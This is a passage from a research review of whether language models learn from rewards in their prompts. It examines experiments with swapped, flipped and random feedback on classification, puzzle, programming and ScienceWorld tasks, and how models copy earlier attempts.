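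Over 10,000 rounds, a model that kept its initial accuracy on Banking77 would have received praise about 8,280 times. Llama received it 7,047 times, about 1,230 fewer. On CLINC150, the shortfall was about 1,680. Llama would have earned more under the swapped rewards if it had ignored its history.

More praise was easy to get under swapped feedback, because nearly every answer earns it. A model could give the same answer to every message, repeating what had earned praise without understanding the messages.

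A conventional bandit algorithm would probably find this strategy. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with such algorithms on Banking77 and TREC, using the prompt and task description from Monea and colleagues. One of the algorithms, LinUCB, turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each category, it keeps a linear formula that predicts the reward from those numbers. It picks the category with the highest prediction after adding a bonus for categories whose predictions are still uncertain.

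Berdica and colleagues found that numerical algorithms of this kind often matched or outperformed the language models on these tasks. Reward alone is therefore enough to learn to sort the bank's messages, even for an algorithm that treats "declined transfer" as one of 77 arms and doesn't know what the label means. They did not swap the rewards, but LinUCB's response follows from how it works. It starts with no information about which category suits a message, so it would learn that most categories earn a reward for almost every message, settle on some of those, and end with an accuracy near zero. Llama behaves very differently under swapped feedback.

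### Why false feedback did so little harm

By the end of a run, a one-in-ten sample of the history contains about 1,000 attempts. At the error rate in the swapped Banking77 run, about 700 of these would be wrong answers marked "correct" and about 300 would be right answers marked "wrong". The model improved despite what seems like plenty of misleading evidence.

One possible explanation is that similar messages share the same right answer, while their wrong answers vary. Suppose the history contains ten complaints about refused transfers. Three have the answer "declined transfer", and the other seven have wrong answers spread over five or six categories. A model that looks for similar messages and copies their most common answer would choose "declined transfer", even though most of the examples are wrong. It could do this without feedback, or with false feedback if it gave that feedback little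 weight.

This would also explain why the model learned nothing without rewards when codes such as "label5" replaced the category names. Its first answers were blind guesses, so the right ones would not have stood out from the wrong ones.

"Wrong" may also be a weak signal even when it is true. Monea and colleagues conclude that language models have fundamental limitations in their implicit reasoning about errors, and runs with only negative feedback in the prompt did badly. Part of the reason is that a mistake reveals little. If all 77 categories are equally likely, "correct" provides 6.3 bits of information and "wrong" provides about 0.02. A model that has narrowed the choice to three categories gets more from "wrong", about 0.6 bits, but it still has to work out which of the other two is right.

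Writing a failed answer into the prompt may also make the model more likely to give it again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that were calling software tools or repairing Python programs. Each model's prompt included a failed action followed by an error message. Among four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

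To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the action without saying whether it had worked. The increase was nearly as large. Having the action in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect, and being told that it had failed made little difference. In the program-repair task, the error message did push the models slightly away from the failed code, but their tendency to copy it was stronger.

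If Llama has a similar tendency, a right answer marked "wrong" could still work as a good example. But the comparison is loose, because Llama 3.1 8B is almost five times the size of the largest model Gumaan tested, and Gumaan's models were given the same problem again immediately after failing. In the bank task, the next message is usually about something else, so the model would have to copy an answer from one message to another.

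None of this explains why true feedback helped so much. If the model gave the feedback almost no weight, 45.8% and 30.8% should have been closer together. The gap may exaggerate that weight, though, because each run's earlier answers appear in its later prompts. A slight preference for answers marked "correct" adds a few more right answers to those prompts, and the advantage can grow over 10,000 rounds. Swapped feedback would conflict with what the model has already learned about the category names, so the same slight preference might never start this process.

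### Was the model just following instructions?

A more basic objection to reading these results as a failure to learn is that the prompt includes the instruction "You must answer correctly." This makes right answers the goal, and the feedback is only evidence about which answers are right. When a customer complains about a refused transfer and the model is told that "declined transfer" is wrong, the best way to follow the instruction may be to disregard the feedback. A person hired to sort the messages might well do the same if the supervisor kept rejecting obviously good answers.

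A few such cases would be enough to justify suspicion. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to its answer to each easy message being correct, and initially assigns a 0.1% probability to the feedback being swapped. An answer is nine times as likely to be marked "wrong" if the feedback is swapped (90%) as if it is accurate (10%). After four easy answers in a row are marked "wrong", the probability of a swap rises from 0.1% to about 87%.

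Instead of just ignoring the feedback, a model that reached this conclusion could read "wrong" as "correct" and recover all the information in true feedback. Its accuracy should then approach the level reached with true feedback, which for Llama was 45.8% and 58.2%. With swapped feedback, Llama reached 28.2% and 44.8%, so it did not fully decode the swap, and on Banking77 it shows no sign of having decoded it.

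In the weaker version of the objection, the model distrusts the feedback and ignores it, so its accuracy should be the same as with no feedback. That fits the Banking77 results well and the CLINC150 results fairly well. But we would expect the same accuracy from a model that can't act on feedback that contradicts what it knows. Because the results fit both explanations, they are weak evidence that language models can't follow a reversed reward. They are better evidence for the narrower conclusion that the words "correct" and "wrong" did not override the model's instructions and prior knowledge combined.

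### How to separate obedience from inability

An experimenter could change only the instruction, for example by telling the model to choose whichever answers are most likely to receive the reply "correct", even if they seem unsuitable. Following the instruction and seeking reward would then require the same choices. If the model still didn't reverse its choices, the original instruction could not be the reason.

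A second change is to replace category names with codes. The model then cannot tell that the feedback is false, because nothing about "label5" makes it a good or bad match for a refused transfer. It should therefore rely on the feedback even if its goal is to answer correctly. Monea and colleagues removed the rewards in their runs with codes but did not report swapping them. The objection about instructions would have been much weaker in that test.

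Together, the two changes would distinguish three explanations for the original result. The table shows whether each one predicts that swapped feedback will turn the model against the right answers:

| Explanation | Told to answer correctly, real names | Told to earn "correct", real names | Told to answer correctly, codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model puts its instructions above the feedback | No | Yes | Yes |
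| The model can't set aside what the names mean | No | No | Yes |
| The model gives the feedback little weight in any setting | No | No | No |

With only two codes, swapping the feedback adds nothing new. If "label1" is right for lost cards and the model is told "wrong" for choosing it, the text is identical to true feedback in a task where "label2" is right. Averaged over both ways of assigning the codes, accuracy with swapped feedback must therefore be 100% minus accuracy with true feedback for the same model and procedure, so any model that learned from true feedback would appear to reverse perfectly. With 77 codes, accuracy starts near 1% and can't visibly fall. Coarse TREC's six categories would be a reasonable compromise, since guessing gives about 17%.

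An experimenter could also adapt Gumaan's comparison to look at individual answers. The model would see one past attempt, such as a question about changing a PIN with the answer "change pin", followed by "correct", "wrong" or a neutral acknowledgement. The experimenter would then measure the probability that it gives the same answer to a similar question. The neutral version shows how much the model copies regardless of feedback. If "wrong" lowers the probability below that level, the model is responding to the sign of the feedback, even if copying keeps its overall accuracy high.

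Kwon and colleagues came closer to testing the changed instruction in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. They told the model to imitate behaviour with higher returns and avoid repeating behaviour with lower ones. The model's results with flipped numerical scores were still indistinguishable from those with true scores, but it did worse with flipped verbal ratings, which ranged from "failure" to "success", than with true ones. This suggests that something besides an instruction to answer correctly also stops models from following reversed rewards. But the same prompt also asked the model to consider which attempts had made "real progress on the task", which gave it a reason to trust its own judgement over the scores. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore rewards that conflict with a model's existing preferences.

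## Does improvement over repeated attempts stop when the scores are flipped?

When a language model tries the same problem many times and gets a score after each try, its results usually improve. When Kwon and colleagues flipped the scores, the model still improved almost as much as it did with true scores. This is hard to reconcile with an influential claim by Song and colleagues (ICLR 2026) that language models maximize the rewards in their prompts, much as a reinforcement-learning algorithm would. The two teams used different models, prompts and measures of success, which may explain much of the conflict.

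### How scores could help a model improve

In Song and colleagues' procedure, the first prompt contains only the task. After each response, a program adds the response and its scores to the prompt and sets the same task again. It also adds an instruction to explore, by giving a response completely different from all earlier ones, or to exploit, by giving one that can earn higher rewards. In the "preset" version the program alternates between the two, and in the "autonomous" version the model chooses.

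One of Song and colleagues' tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and, in separate calls, scored each step by whether 24 was still within reach: 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". The table below shows one attempt from their paper, for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The last column shows the scores with their signs reversed, which Song and colleagues did not try.

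| Step | Numbers left | Score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 | 0 |
| 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The true scores show where the attempt went wrong. Keeping the first two steps and multiplying at the end gives 24. A player who followed the reversed scores would instead drop the two good steps and keep the bad one.

After 50 attempts, the preset version had solved 90% of the problems, the autonomous version 84%, and Best-of-N, which makes independent attempts and keeps the best, 49%. These figures are running maximums, meaning that a problem counts as solved once any attempt has solved it, so they can't fall and normally rise even if the model learns nothing. Retrying alone can raise the figure considerably, since a single attempt solved only 6% of the problems.

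Best-of-N gets the same credit for retrying, so retrying doesn't explain the remaining 41 points. They might come from the scores, from the earlier attempts themselves, or from the instruction to try something completely different, which keeps the model from wasting attempts on repeats.

The method also did well on two other tasks:

- In creative writing, GPT-4.1 had to write four paragraphs that ended with four unrelated sentences, and it scored its own drafts for coherence. An automated judge preferred the 50th draft to the Best-of-N draft in 94% of comparisons. Against Reflexion, in which the model reads its own written reflections on past attempts instead of the attempts, the figure was 59%.
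- In ScienceWorld, the text game about school science, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100. Best-of-N reached 75, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its work in words and revises it, reached 83. The game supplied these scores, so the model was not marking its own work.

### What happened when every score was zero

To check that the scores mattered, Song and colleagues set them all to 0 and left the attempts in the prompt. Results got worse, but they only plot the drop and do not state its size. They never reversed the scores, so the test can't show whether a model would then reverse its choices or merely stop improving.

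In the Game of 24, a score of zero marks a dead end, so setting every score to zero, unlike removing the scores, labels good steps as dead ends. A model that trusted the zeros would abandon 9 + 10 = 19, even though that step leads to a solution. The drop could therefore come from the false low scores rather than the loss of true high scores.

Song and colleagues also ran a version with no scores, and it too did worse. But that version always used the exploration instruction, so the model never got an instruction to build on its best attempts. Either the missing scores or the change in instructions could have lowered the results.

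Better evidence comes from a task in which GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 research papers from their titles alone. The papers came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. Each score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, and Reflexion reached 0.46. The model reached 0.59 over 200 attempts when the prompt included its earlier attempts and their scores.

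The model seems unlikely to have improved this much without using the scores. However, its abstracts may simply have grown longer or more varied as the history grew, which could raise the result because this measure doesn't penalize extra words. Reversing the scores would test that explanation. A model that follows the reversed scores should write abstracts that share less and less wording with the real ones, and a starting value near 0.44 leaves plenty of room for the overlap to fall.

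Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B. These components control how much each part of a text affects the processing of other parts. The researchers took five past attempts at each of 100 writing tasks and randomly labelled each with a score of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt varied with its score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Attention was higher for high-scoring attempts in 249 of these heads and for low-scoring attempts in 348.

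The scores affect how the model processes its history. Some attention heads may be reacting only to the change from "1" to "10", and a control that put the same numbers in an irrelevant field, such as a page number, would show how many. Kwon and colleagues agree that models read the scores but dispute how much this changes the results.

### What happened when the scores were flipped

Kwon and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen-3.5-9B. They used 40 tasks each from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are collections of short Python programming problems, and 40 from ScienceWorld. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and they repeated everything three times. The prompts contained past attempts with true scores, flipped scores, random scores or no scores.

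With flipped scores, the model stayed well above the no-history baseline on all three collections and kept more than half the benefit of true scores. On the two programming collections, it did slightly worse than with true scores.

The reversal ratio is uninformative here because runs with true scores did hardly better than runs with no scores. The table gives the average advantage of true scores at the end of the runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The programming figures are in percentage points of tests passed, and the ScienceWorld figures are in game points.

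| Collection | True minus random scores | True minus no scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | 3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | 2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | 1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | 2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

Every interval includes zero, but they are wide. On HumanEval+, true scores could have given a benefit of 13 points over no scores, which would be substantial. Kwon and colleagues do not report this kind of test for flipped scores, so the central finding depends on the curves. They did repeat the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and the differences between true, flipped and random scores were again no larger than the variation between repeats.

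Programming may be a poor test of whether a model follows flipped scores. A model that sees its correct program reported as passing 0% of the tests might try a different approach, and the new program could also be correct. The objection about instructions also applies, because the prompt asked the model only to solve the problem again, not to earn a high score.

The ScienceWorld result is harder to explain away because some mistakes in the game carry a penalty of −100, and flipping the scores gives the worst attempts the highest totals. A model that followed its instruction to imitate attempts with high totals should have copied those attempts and done worse than with no history.

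### Few problems counted as sensitive to reward

Kwon and colleagues' second experiment used a fixed history of five attempts at each problem, so only the scores differed between conditions. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming collection, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. Each result is the average of 15 answers.

The pairs fall into three groups. A pair shows no improvement if true scores do not beat the no-history baseline. It is reward-sensitive if true scores beat the baseline, flipped scores and random scores. It is reward-agnostic if true scores beat the baseline but random or flipped scores do at least as well as true scores.

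| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 pairs (3.9%) were reward-sensitive, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that the scores have little direct influence. But a share this low suggests a problem with the measure.

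If the scores had no effect and no conditions tied, true scores would rank first of the three by chance at least a third of the time. At least 49 or so of the 147 pairs that improved would then count as reward-sensitive, but only 14 did. Either the models did worse with true scores than with false ones, or ties were very common. Ties are the likelier explanation, and the rules count a tie as reward-agnostic. If the scores had no effect, 14 outright wins would imply about 42 pairs without a tie for first place and about 105 with one.

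Ties are common when a model gets nearly everything right. Suppose five past attempts raise a model's success rate on a problem to 97%, whatever their scores. With 15 answers per condition, each either right or wrong, true scores would come out strictly ahead of both alternatives about 9% of the time. If true scores raised the success rate to 99% while false ones left it at 97%, this would happen about 12% of the time, so the classification can barely distinguish the two cases. The observed share is 14 of 147, or 9.5%.

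The differences between models fit this explanation. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 problems, 2 of which were reward-sensitive. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-3-4B each improved on 10, of which 2 were reward-sensitive. A stronger model reaches a perfect score more often, so it should produce more ties. These numbers are too small to prove the explanation, though.

The classification can miss a real effect even when accuracy is far from perfect. If a model solved a problem 80% of the time with true scores and 70% with either kind of false score, true scores would come strictly first only about half the time with 15 answers per condition. A pair also counts as reward-agnostic if either kind of false score does as well as true scores, so a clear drop with flipped scores doesn't count when random scores happen to do as well as true ones.

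The 213 pairs without improvement provide little evidence about reward, because many may be problems that the model always or never solved. The five attempts at such a problem would probably all have had the same score, so the model could not have used even true scores to tell which attempt to follow. A more informative analysis would use only problems where the five attempts had different scores, and report the average difference between true and flipped scores with its margin of error.

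Kwon and colleagues applied the same three labels to their first experiment, in which the history grew with each attempt. On MBPP+, half of the problems that improved were reward-sensitive, a much larger share than with fixed histories. Luck could explain part of this difference, as there were only 40 problems. Scores may also have a small influence on each attempt that builds up over 50 attempts.

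### Broken attempts were about as useful as working ones

If the scores contribute so little, the benefit must come mainly from the attempts. Kwon and colleagues, again using Qwen-3.5-9B, tested what makes an attempt useful by filling the prompt with ten attempts of different kinds.

| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+ (tests passed) | ScienceWorld (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 25.0% | −32.5 |
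| Attempts saved from an earlier run with scores | 24.5% | −42.2 |
| Saved attempts, middle part shuffled | 24.3% | −38.6 |
| Saved attempts, spliced together | 25.1% | −39.7 |
| Saved attempts, with a random token inserted | 24.2% | not tested |
| Attempts at a different task | 12.2% | −43.0 |
| Random actions or code | 10.2% | −68.2 |

Shuffling, splicing and inserting a token made almost no difference on MBPP+, although the inserted token caused a syntax error and most of the spliced programs would not run. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt rather than its meaning. They compare this with Min and colleagues' finding that labelled examples remain useful when the labels are random.

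That conclusion goes too far, because the damaged attempts still contained most of their original content. A shuffled ScienceWorld attempt keeps all of its actions, and the first and last stay in place. Kwon and colleagues describe splicing as mixing segments from different tasks, but the example they print interleaves two correct programs for the same problem. A competent programmer, and perhaps the model, could recover a solution from it. The results do show that an attempt can be useful even if it doesn't work.

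They also say the attempts must come from the same task. This holds on MBPP+, where attempts at a different task halved the score. In ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as the saved ones (−43.0 and −42.2). The comparison also lacks a no-history baseline, so it is unclear whether the better histories raised scores or the worse ones lowered them.

Still, the result makes the flipped-score runs less surprising. If a program that doesn't run is as useful an example as one that does, a working program with a score of 0 should be useful too.

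The quality of the attempts still mattered. The model did better when Kwon and colleagues filled the prompt with the highest-scoring attempts than when they used the lowest-scoring ones. A score can therefore help if a program uses it to choose what the model sees, even if the score itself has little effect on the model. Monea and colleagues similarly got their best results by removing wrong answers from the prompt.

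### Why the two teams got different results

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can settle the matter:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Tasks | Game of 24, creative writing, ScienceWorld | Python problems, ScienceWorld |
| Instructions | Be different, or earn higher rewards | Solve the problem again (Python); imitate high totals (ScienceWorld) |
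| Source of the scores | The model itself, or the game | Automatic tests, or the game |
| What the scores apply to | Each step, except in creative writing | The whole attempt |
| Main measure | Mostly the best result so far | The average result of each attempt |
| False scores | All zero | Flipped or random |

The choice of measure could matter a great deal. If a model solved a hard problem on 2% of attempts without useful scores and on 4% with them, the average result per attempt would differ by 2 points, too little to detect in the data that Kwon and colleagues collected. But the chance of solving the problem at least once in 50 attempts would rise from 64% to 87%. A running maximum can therefore turn a small effect of reward into a large one, so both teams could be right about what they measured. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because Song and colleagues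 also plot ordinary averages for the runs with zero scores.

Scores for individual steps are also easier to use than totals. In the Game of 24 example, a model can identify the bad step from the scores 3, 3 and 0, but not from their total of 6. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues showed the model that focusing on the water had earned 66 points and that several later actions had earned nothing. Kwon and colleagues gave their model only the total for each attempt. If the model couldn't tell which actions had earned the points, true and flipped totals would have been equally useless to it.

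The models also differed in how much they could write before acting. GPT-4.1 worked through the Game of 24 step by step and planned its passages before writing them. In ScienceWorld, Qwen-3.5-9B had to reply with a single action and no explanation, in at most 32 tokens, so it couldn't compare ten past attempts in writing. Kwon and colleagues report that scores still made little difference when they told the model to explore, exploit or reason about rewards. But when they measured how often it repeated a given attempt, it favoured its best attempt more if it could write a short thought first.

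Qwen-3.5-9B was also much worse at ScienceWorld. Its averages in the table of damaged attempts are all below zero, which means many attempts must have ended in the large penalty. It may have improved mainly by learning which actions end the game, and it could learn this from the text of past attempts without any scores.

The source of the scores is a less convincing explanation. Automatic tests give a model information it may not have, whereas a model that scores its own work could reach the same judgement without the score. If the source explained the difference, true scores should have mattered more to Kwon and colleagues' model. Both teams also took their ScienceWorld scores from the game, yet their results on that task disagree.

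The simplest way to resolve the disagreement would be to repeat the Game of 24 experiment with the step scores reversed and the attempts, instructions and model unchanged. If GPT-4.1 follows the scores, it should stop building on promising first steps and do worse than with no scores.

### Stronger models

Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger models respond more to reward. Their second experiment included models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5-mini, but those were the models most affected by ties.

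Song and colleagues tried their method on a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Its success rate rose from 67% to 80% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and from 52% to 60% on problems from HMMT, a harder one. But they did not test false scores in this experiment, so the gains could come from retrying and seeing earlier attempts. *TR-ICRL* (2026) nevertheless cites their work as evidence that models can refine their own strategies, then addresses how to obtain rewards when no correct answers are available.

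Tests with false feedback on a larger model come from biology. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, asked language models to find genes that affect a given process in human cells. The model picked 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the measured effect of each one, with a note of whether it was a "hit". In a second version, they shuffled the results among the genes. Summed over five datasets, the average numbers of hits were:

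| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 195 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |

None of the models benefited from true results. Picking genes at random would find about 150 hits, so Qwen-2-7B had learned nothing useful from any source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than chance, but it did equally well with false results, which suggests that it relied on prior knowledge of genes. The true results did contain useful information in at least some datasets. In one, a standard statistical method found 148 hits, while Claude found 59.

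Newer models seem to make more use of such results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) retested this with language models from several families, and all of them found fewer hits when the experimenters removed the labels marking past hits. It also cites work by Wainrib and colleagues in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its insensitivity to shuffled results may not be typical of current models.

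However, removing labels is a different test from shuffling them, because a model without labels has less information but no false information. A model could also use the labels only to recognize what kind of gene the experiment is about. To find out whether the newer models follow the sign of the feedback, an experimenter would have to swap the labels for hits and failures and see whether the models start to avoid the genes they used to look for.

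## How much does a score change the chance that a model repeats an earlier action?

A model's average result depends on many things besides the scores in its prompt, so a weak response to reward could easily go unnoticed. A more direct test is to change the score of one past attempt and measure how likely the model is to repeat it. When Kwon and colleagues did this with Qwen-3.5-9B, higher scores made a repeat more likely and lower scores made it less likely, as they would for a reinforcement learner. But changing the score had a small effect compared with including the attempt in the prompt at all.

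### Removing one attempt from the prompt

For each Python problem, Kwon and colleagues filled the prompt with ten programs that the model had written earlier. They took the programs with the lowest and highest scores and calculated a "leave-one-out" difference for each:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{program} \mid \text{all ten programs}) - \log P(\text{program} \mid \text{the other nine}).$$

Both terms are per-token averages. A positive difference means that seeing the program makes the model more likely to write it again. Without any scores in the prompt, the difference for the worst program was 0.416, so its tokens became about 1.5 times as likely on average.

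| Scores in the prompt | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| True, but with this program's score flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 |
| All flipped | 0.494 | 0.151 |
| All random | 0.417 | 0.153 |
| All zero | 0.407 | 0.147 |

Even without scores, seeing the worst program mattered more than seeing the best one, probably because good programs for the same problem resemble each other. If one is missing from the prompt, others like it remain, whereas a failed program may contain a mistake that appears nowhere else.

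### A weak effect in the right direction

The true low score reduced the worst program's difference from 0.416 to 0.360, and a false high score raised it to 0.474. The reversal ratio is about 1.04, where 1 means the two changes are equal and opposite. For the best program the ratio is about 1.4, but it means little because the true score had raised the difference by only 0.011. Kwon and colleagues give no margins of error, so even the ratio of 1.04 doesn't establish that the two changes are exactly the same size.

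The true-score and flipped-score results average 0.417 for the worst program and 0.160 for the best, both almost identical to the results without scores. These averages therefore fit a simple sum, in which seeing a program adds a fixed amount and its score adds or subtracts a smaller one. The fixed amount is about 7 times the score's contribution for the worst program and about 12 times for the best.

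The worst program's other results fit this too. Random scores returned the difference to its value without scores, and setting every score to zero nearly did. A zero made the program clearly less likely only when other programs had higher scores, which suggests that the model compares scores rather than just reacting to the digit.

Kwon and colleagues call the effect of reward small because changing a program's own score moved the difference by at most 0.058 from its value without scores, or 14% of 0.416. That comparison may understate the effect, since going from the true score to the flipped one moved the worst program's difference by 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. Log-probabilities also add over tokens, so for a program of 50 tokens, a change of 0.114 per token makes the whole program about 300 times as likely. Having the program in the prompt, which adds 0.416 per token, makes it about a billion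 times as likely. Both factors are large because any exact text is very unlikely to begin with, and neither measures how often the model will repeat itself.

### How often the model repeated itself

Kwon and colleagues had the model write 500 programs in each condition. They counted a new program as a repeat if its syntax tree, which represents its structure, matched that of a past program.

| Prompt | Repeats of the worst program | Repeats of the best program | Repeats of any of the ten |
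|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |

True scores again made the model repeat the best program more often and the worst one less often. Flipping a program's score raised the repeat rate to 3.0% for the worst program and lowered it to 1.6% for the best. However, Kwon and colleagues' fuller results give 3.6% and 2.4% for the same condition, so these rates are too uncertain to calculate a useful reversal ratio.

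Chance alone can apparently move these rates by a few tenths of a percentage point. Setting the worst program's score to zero left its leave-one-out difference unchanged to four decimal places, so its score was probably zero already and the prompts were identical. Yet the model repeated the program 2.5% of the time in one run and 2.2% in the other. For comparison, the whole effect of the true score on the worst program was 0.6 percentage points.

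Moving a program to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect, but only if the program was good. The rate at which the model repeated the best program rose from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the fuller results), while the rate for the worst program rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. Adding five extra copies raised the rates to 22.8% for the best program and 3.5% for the worst.

This complicates Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that position matters more than reward. By the leave-one-out measure, moving the worst program to the end had about the same effect as flipping its score (0.466 and 0.474). This also means the model was not simply copying whatever it had read last. It may have responded to the good program's quality or given more weight to the last program's score. An experimenter could test these explanations by putting the best program last with a score of zero. If the model still repeated it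 13% of the time, it would be responding to the program's quality rather than its score.

When the model wrote a short thought first, it repeated the best program 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%.

### Telling the model not to repeat itself

Kwon and colleagues also told the model to avoid repeating failures and take a meaningfully different direction. This made almost no difference, and the model still repeated one of the ten programs about 30% of the time.

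Gumaan got the same result with small models after a software call failed. An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability of a repeat by 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.21. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of what had gone wrong lowered the log-probability by 13.22, making a repeat about 550,000 times less likely. When the error message quoted the failed call, so that it appeared twice in the prompt, a repeat became about twice as likely.

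Kwon and colleagues also reduced repetition by replacing the ten programs in the prompt with a written summary of the programs' failings. The model then reproduced one of the programs about 12% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the prompt contained no history. So the model could act on information about failure when the failed text was not there to copy.

The harm from copying a mistake can outweigh the benefit of learning from it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models scored 6.1 percentage points lower when they saw their own failed program than when they started fresh. Showing them two correct solutions to other problems did not lower their scores, so the longer prompt did not cause the drop. The drop disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.

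*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long, multi-step tasks. The more errors the experimenters inserted into a model's history, the more errors it went on to make, even among the largest models that did not reason before answering. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that over 75% of the wrong answers seven open-weight models gave to multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake from the prompt. Some of that overlap is inevitable because each question has only a few options.

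A record of failure sometimes discourages a repeat. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that recording a failed move made its probability largely independent of how likely the move had been before. Moves the model would rarely have chosen became more likely. Mistakes it was already likely to make became less likely than if the attempt had been deleted, but the model still made them fairly often. Kwon and colleagues' worst programs resemble the rare moves, since the model wrote each of them only 0.7% of the time when it had not seen them.

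### Copying the most common action in a bandit

Copying is easier to separate from judgement with coloured buttons than with programs, because a program's text gives clues to its quality and a button's colour does not. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a bandit with ten coloured buttons. They generated a short history of random presses and their rewards, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and measured the probability the model gave to each button.

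The models' choices fell into three groups. A "greedy" choice was the button with the best reward so far, a "frequent" choice was the most common button when another had given a better reward, and "other" covered the rest. The 2-billion-parameter model made the frequent choice 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. As repetitions increased, the small model became more certain of its choice and the large one less certain.

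Schmied and colleagues did not reverse any rewards, but their results suggest that reversal would probably have little effect on the small model, which favoured the common button over one with a higher reward. The large model mostly chose the button with the best reward, so reversal should change which button it chose.

They then trained the small model by conventional reinforcement learning, which changed its weights to favour reasoning and choices that had earned rewards. For histories with at most ten repetitions, its share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%. "Other" choices rose from 8% to 35%, so greedy choices rose only from 22% to 30%. Training reduced copying more than it increased choices of the button with the best reward in the prompt. Some of the "other" choices may have been useful exploration, since the model also learned to try more buttons. Over the full range of repetitions,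 the trained model still made the frequent choice 67% of the time.

### What flipped labels have shown since 2022

Min and colleagues found that random labels did little harm in ordinary in-context learning, and Kwon and colleagues argue that rewards work the same way. But later experiments showed that labels can matter a great deal.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in six two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class in the prompt. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which is about two thirds of the way from guessing (50%) to a complete reversal (9.7%). The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing, although *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* describes models of that size as adopting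 the flipped labels.

Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below the level of guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training on examples with arbitrary labels, none of them flipped, restored the ability to follow flipped labels. The reward experiments mostly used instruction-tuned models, so some of the models' resistance to reversed rewards may come from instruction tuning.

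#### Examples against word meanings

To follow flipped labels, a model must go against what the label words mean. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) separately measured the influence of the examples and of the label words' meanings in Qwen3 models. Each prompt had twelve examples, with either normal or swapped labels. For each version, they measured the log-probability of the label that the examples supported minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the two results is the influence of the examples, and half the difference is the influence of the words' meanings.

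| Model size | Follows the examples | Follows the words | Result with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew more. The two cancelled out in the smallest model, while in the largest the examples' swapped labels clearly outweighed the other influence. Instruction tuning made both about 2.5 times as strong in the 4-billion-parameter model and hardly changed their relative strength, so it doesn't always weaken a model's ability to follow swapped labels.

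Gao and Gao also traced how the models use the examples. Some attention heads record the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. Other heads find the labels of sentences in the same class as the new one and copy them, so adopting a reversed labelling is also a kind of copying.

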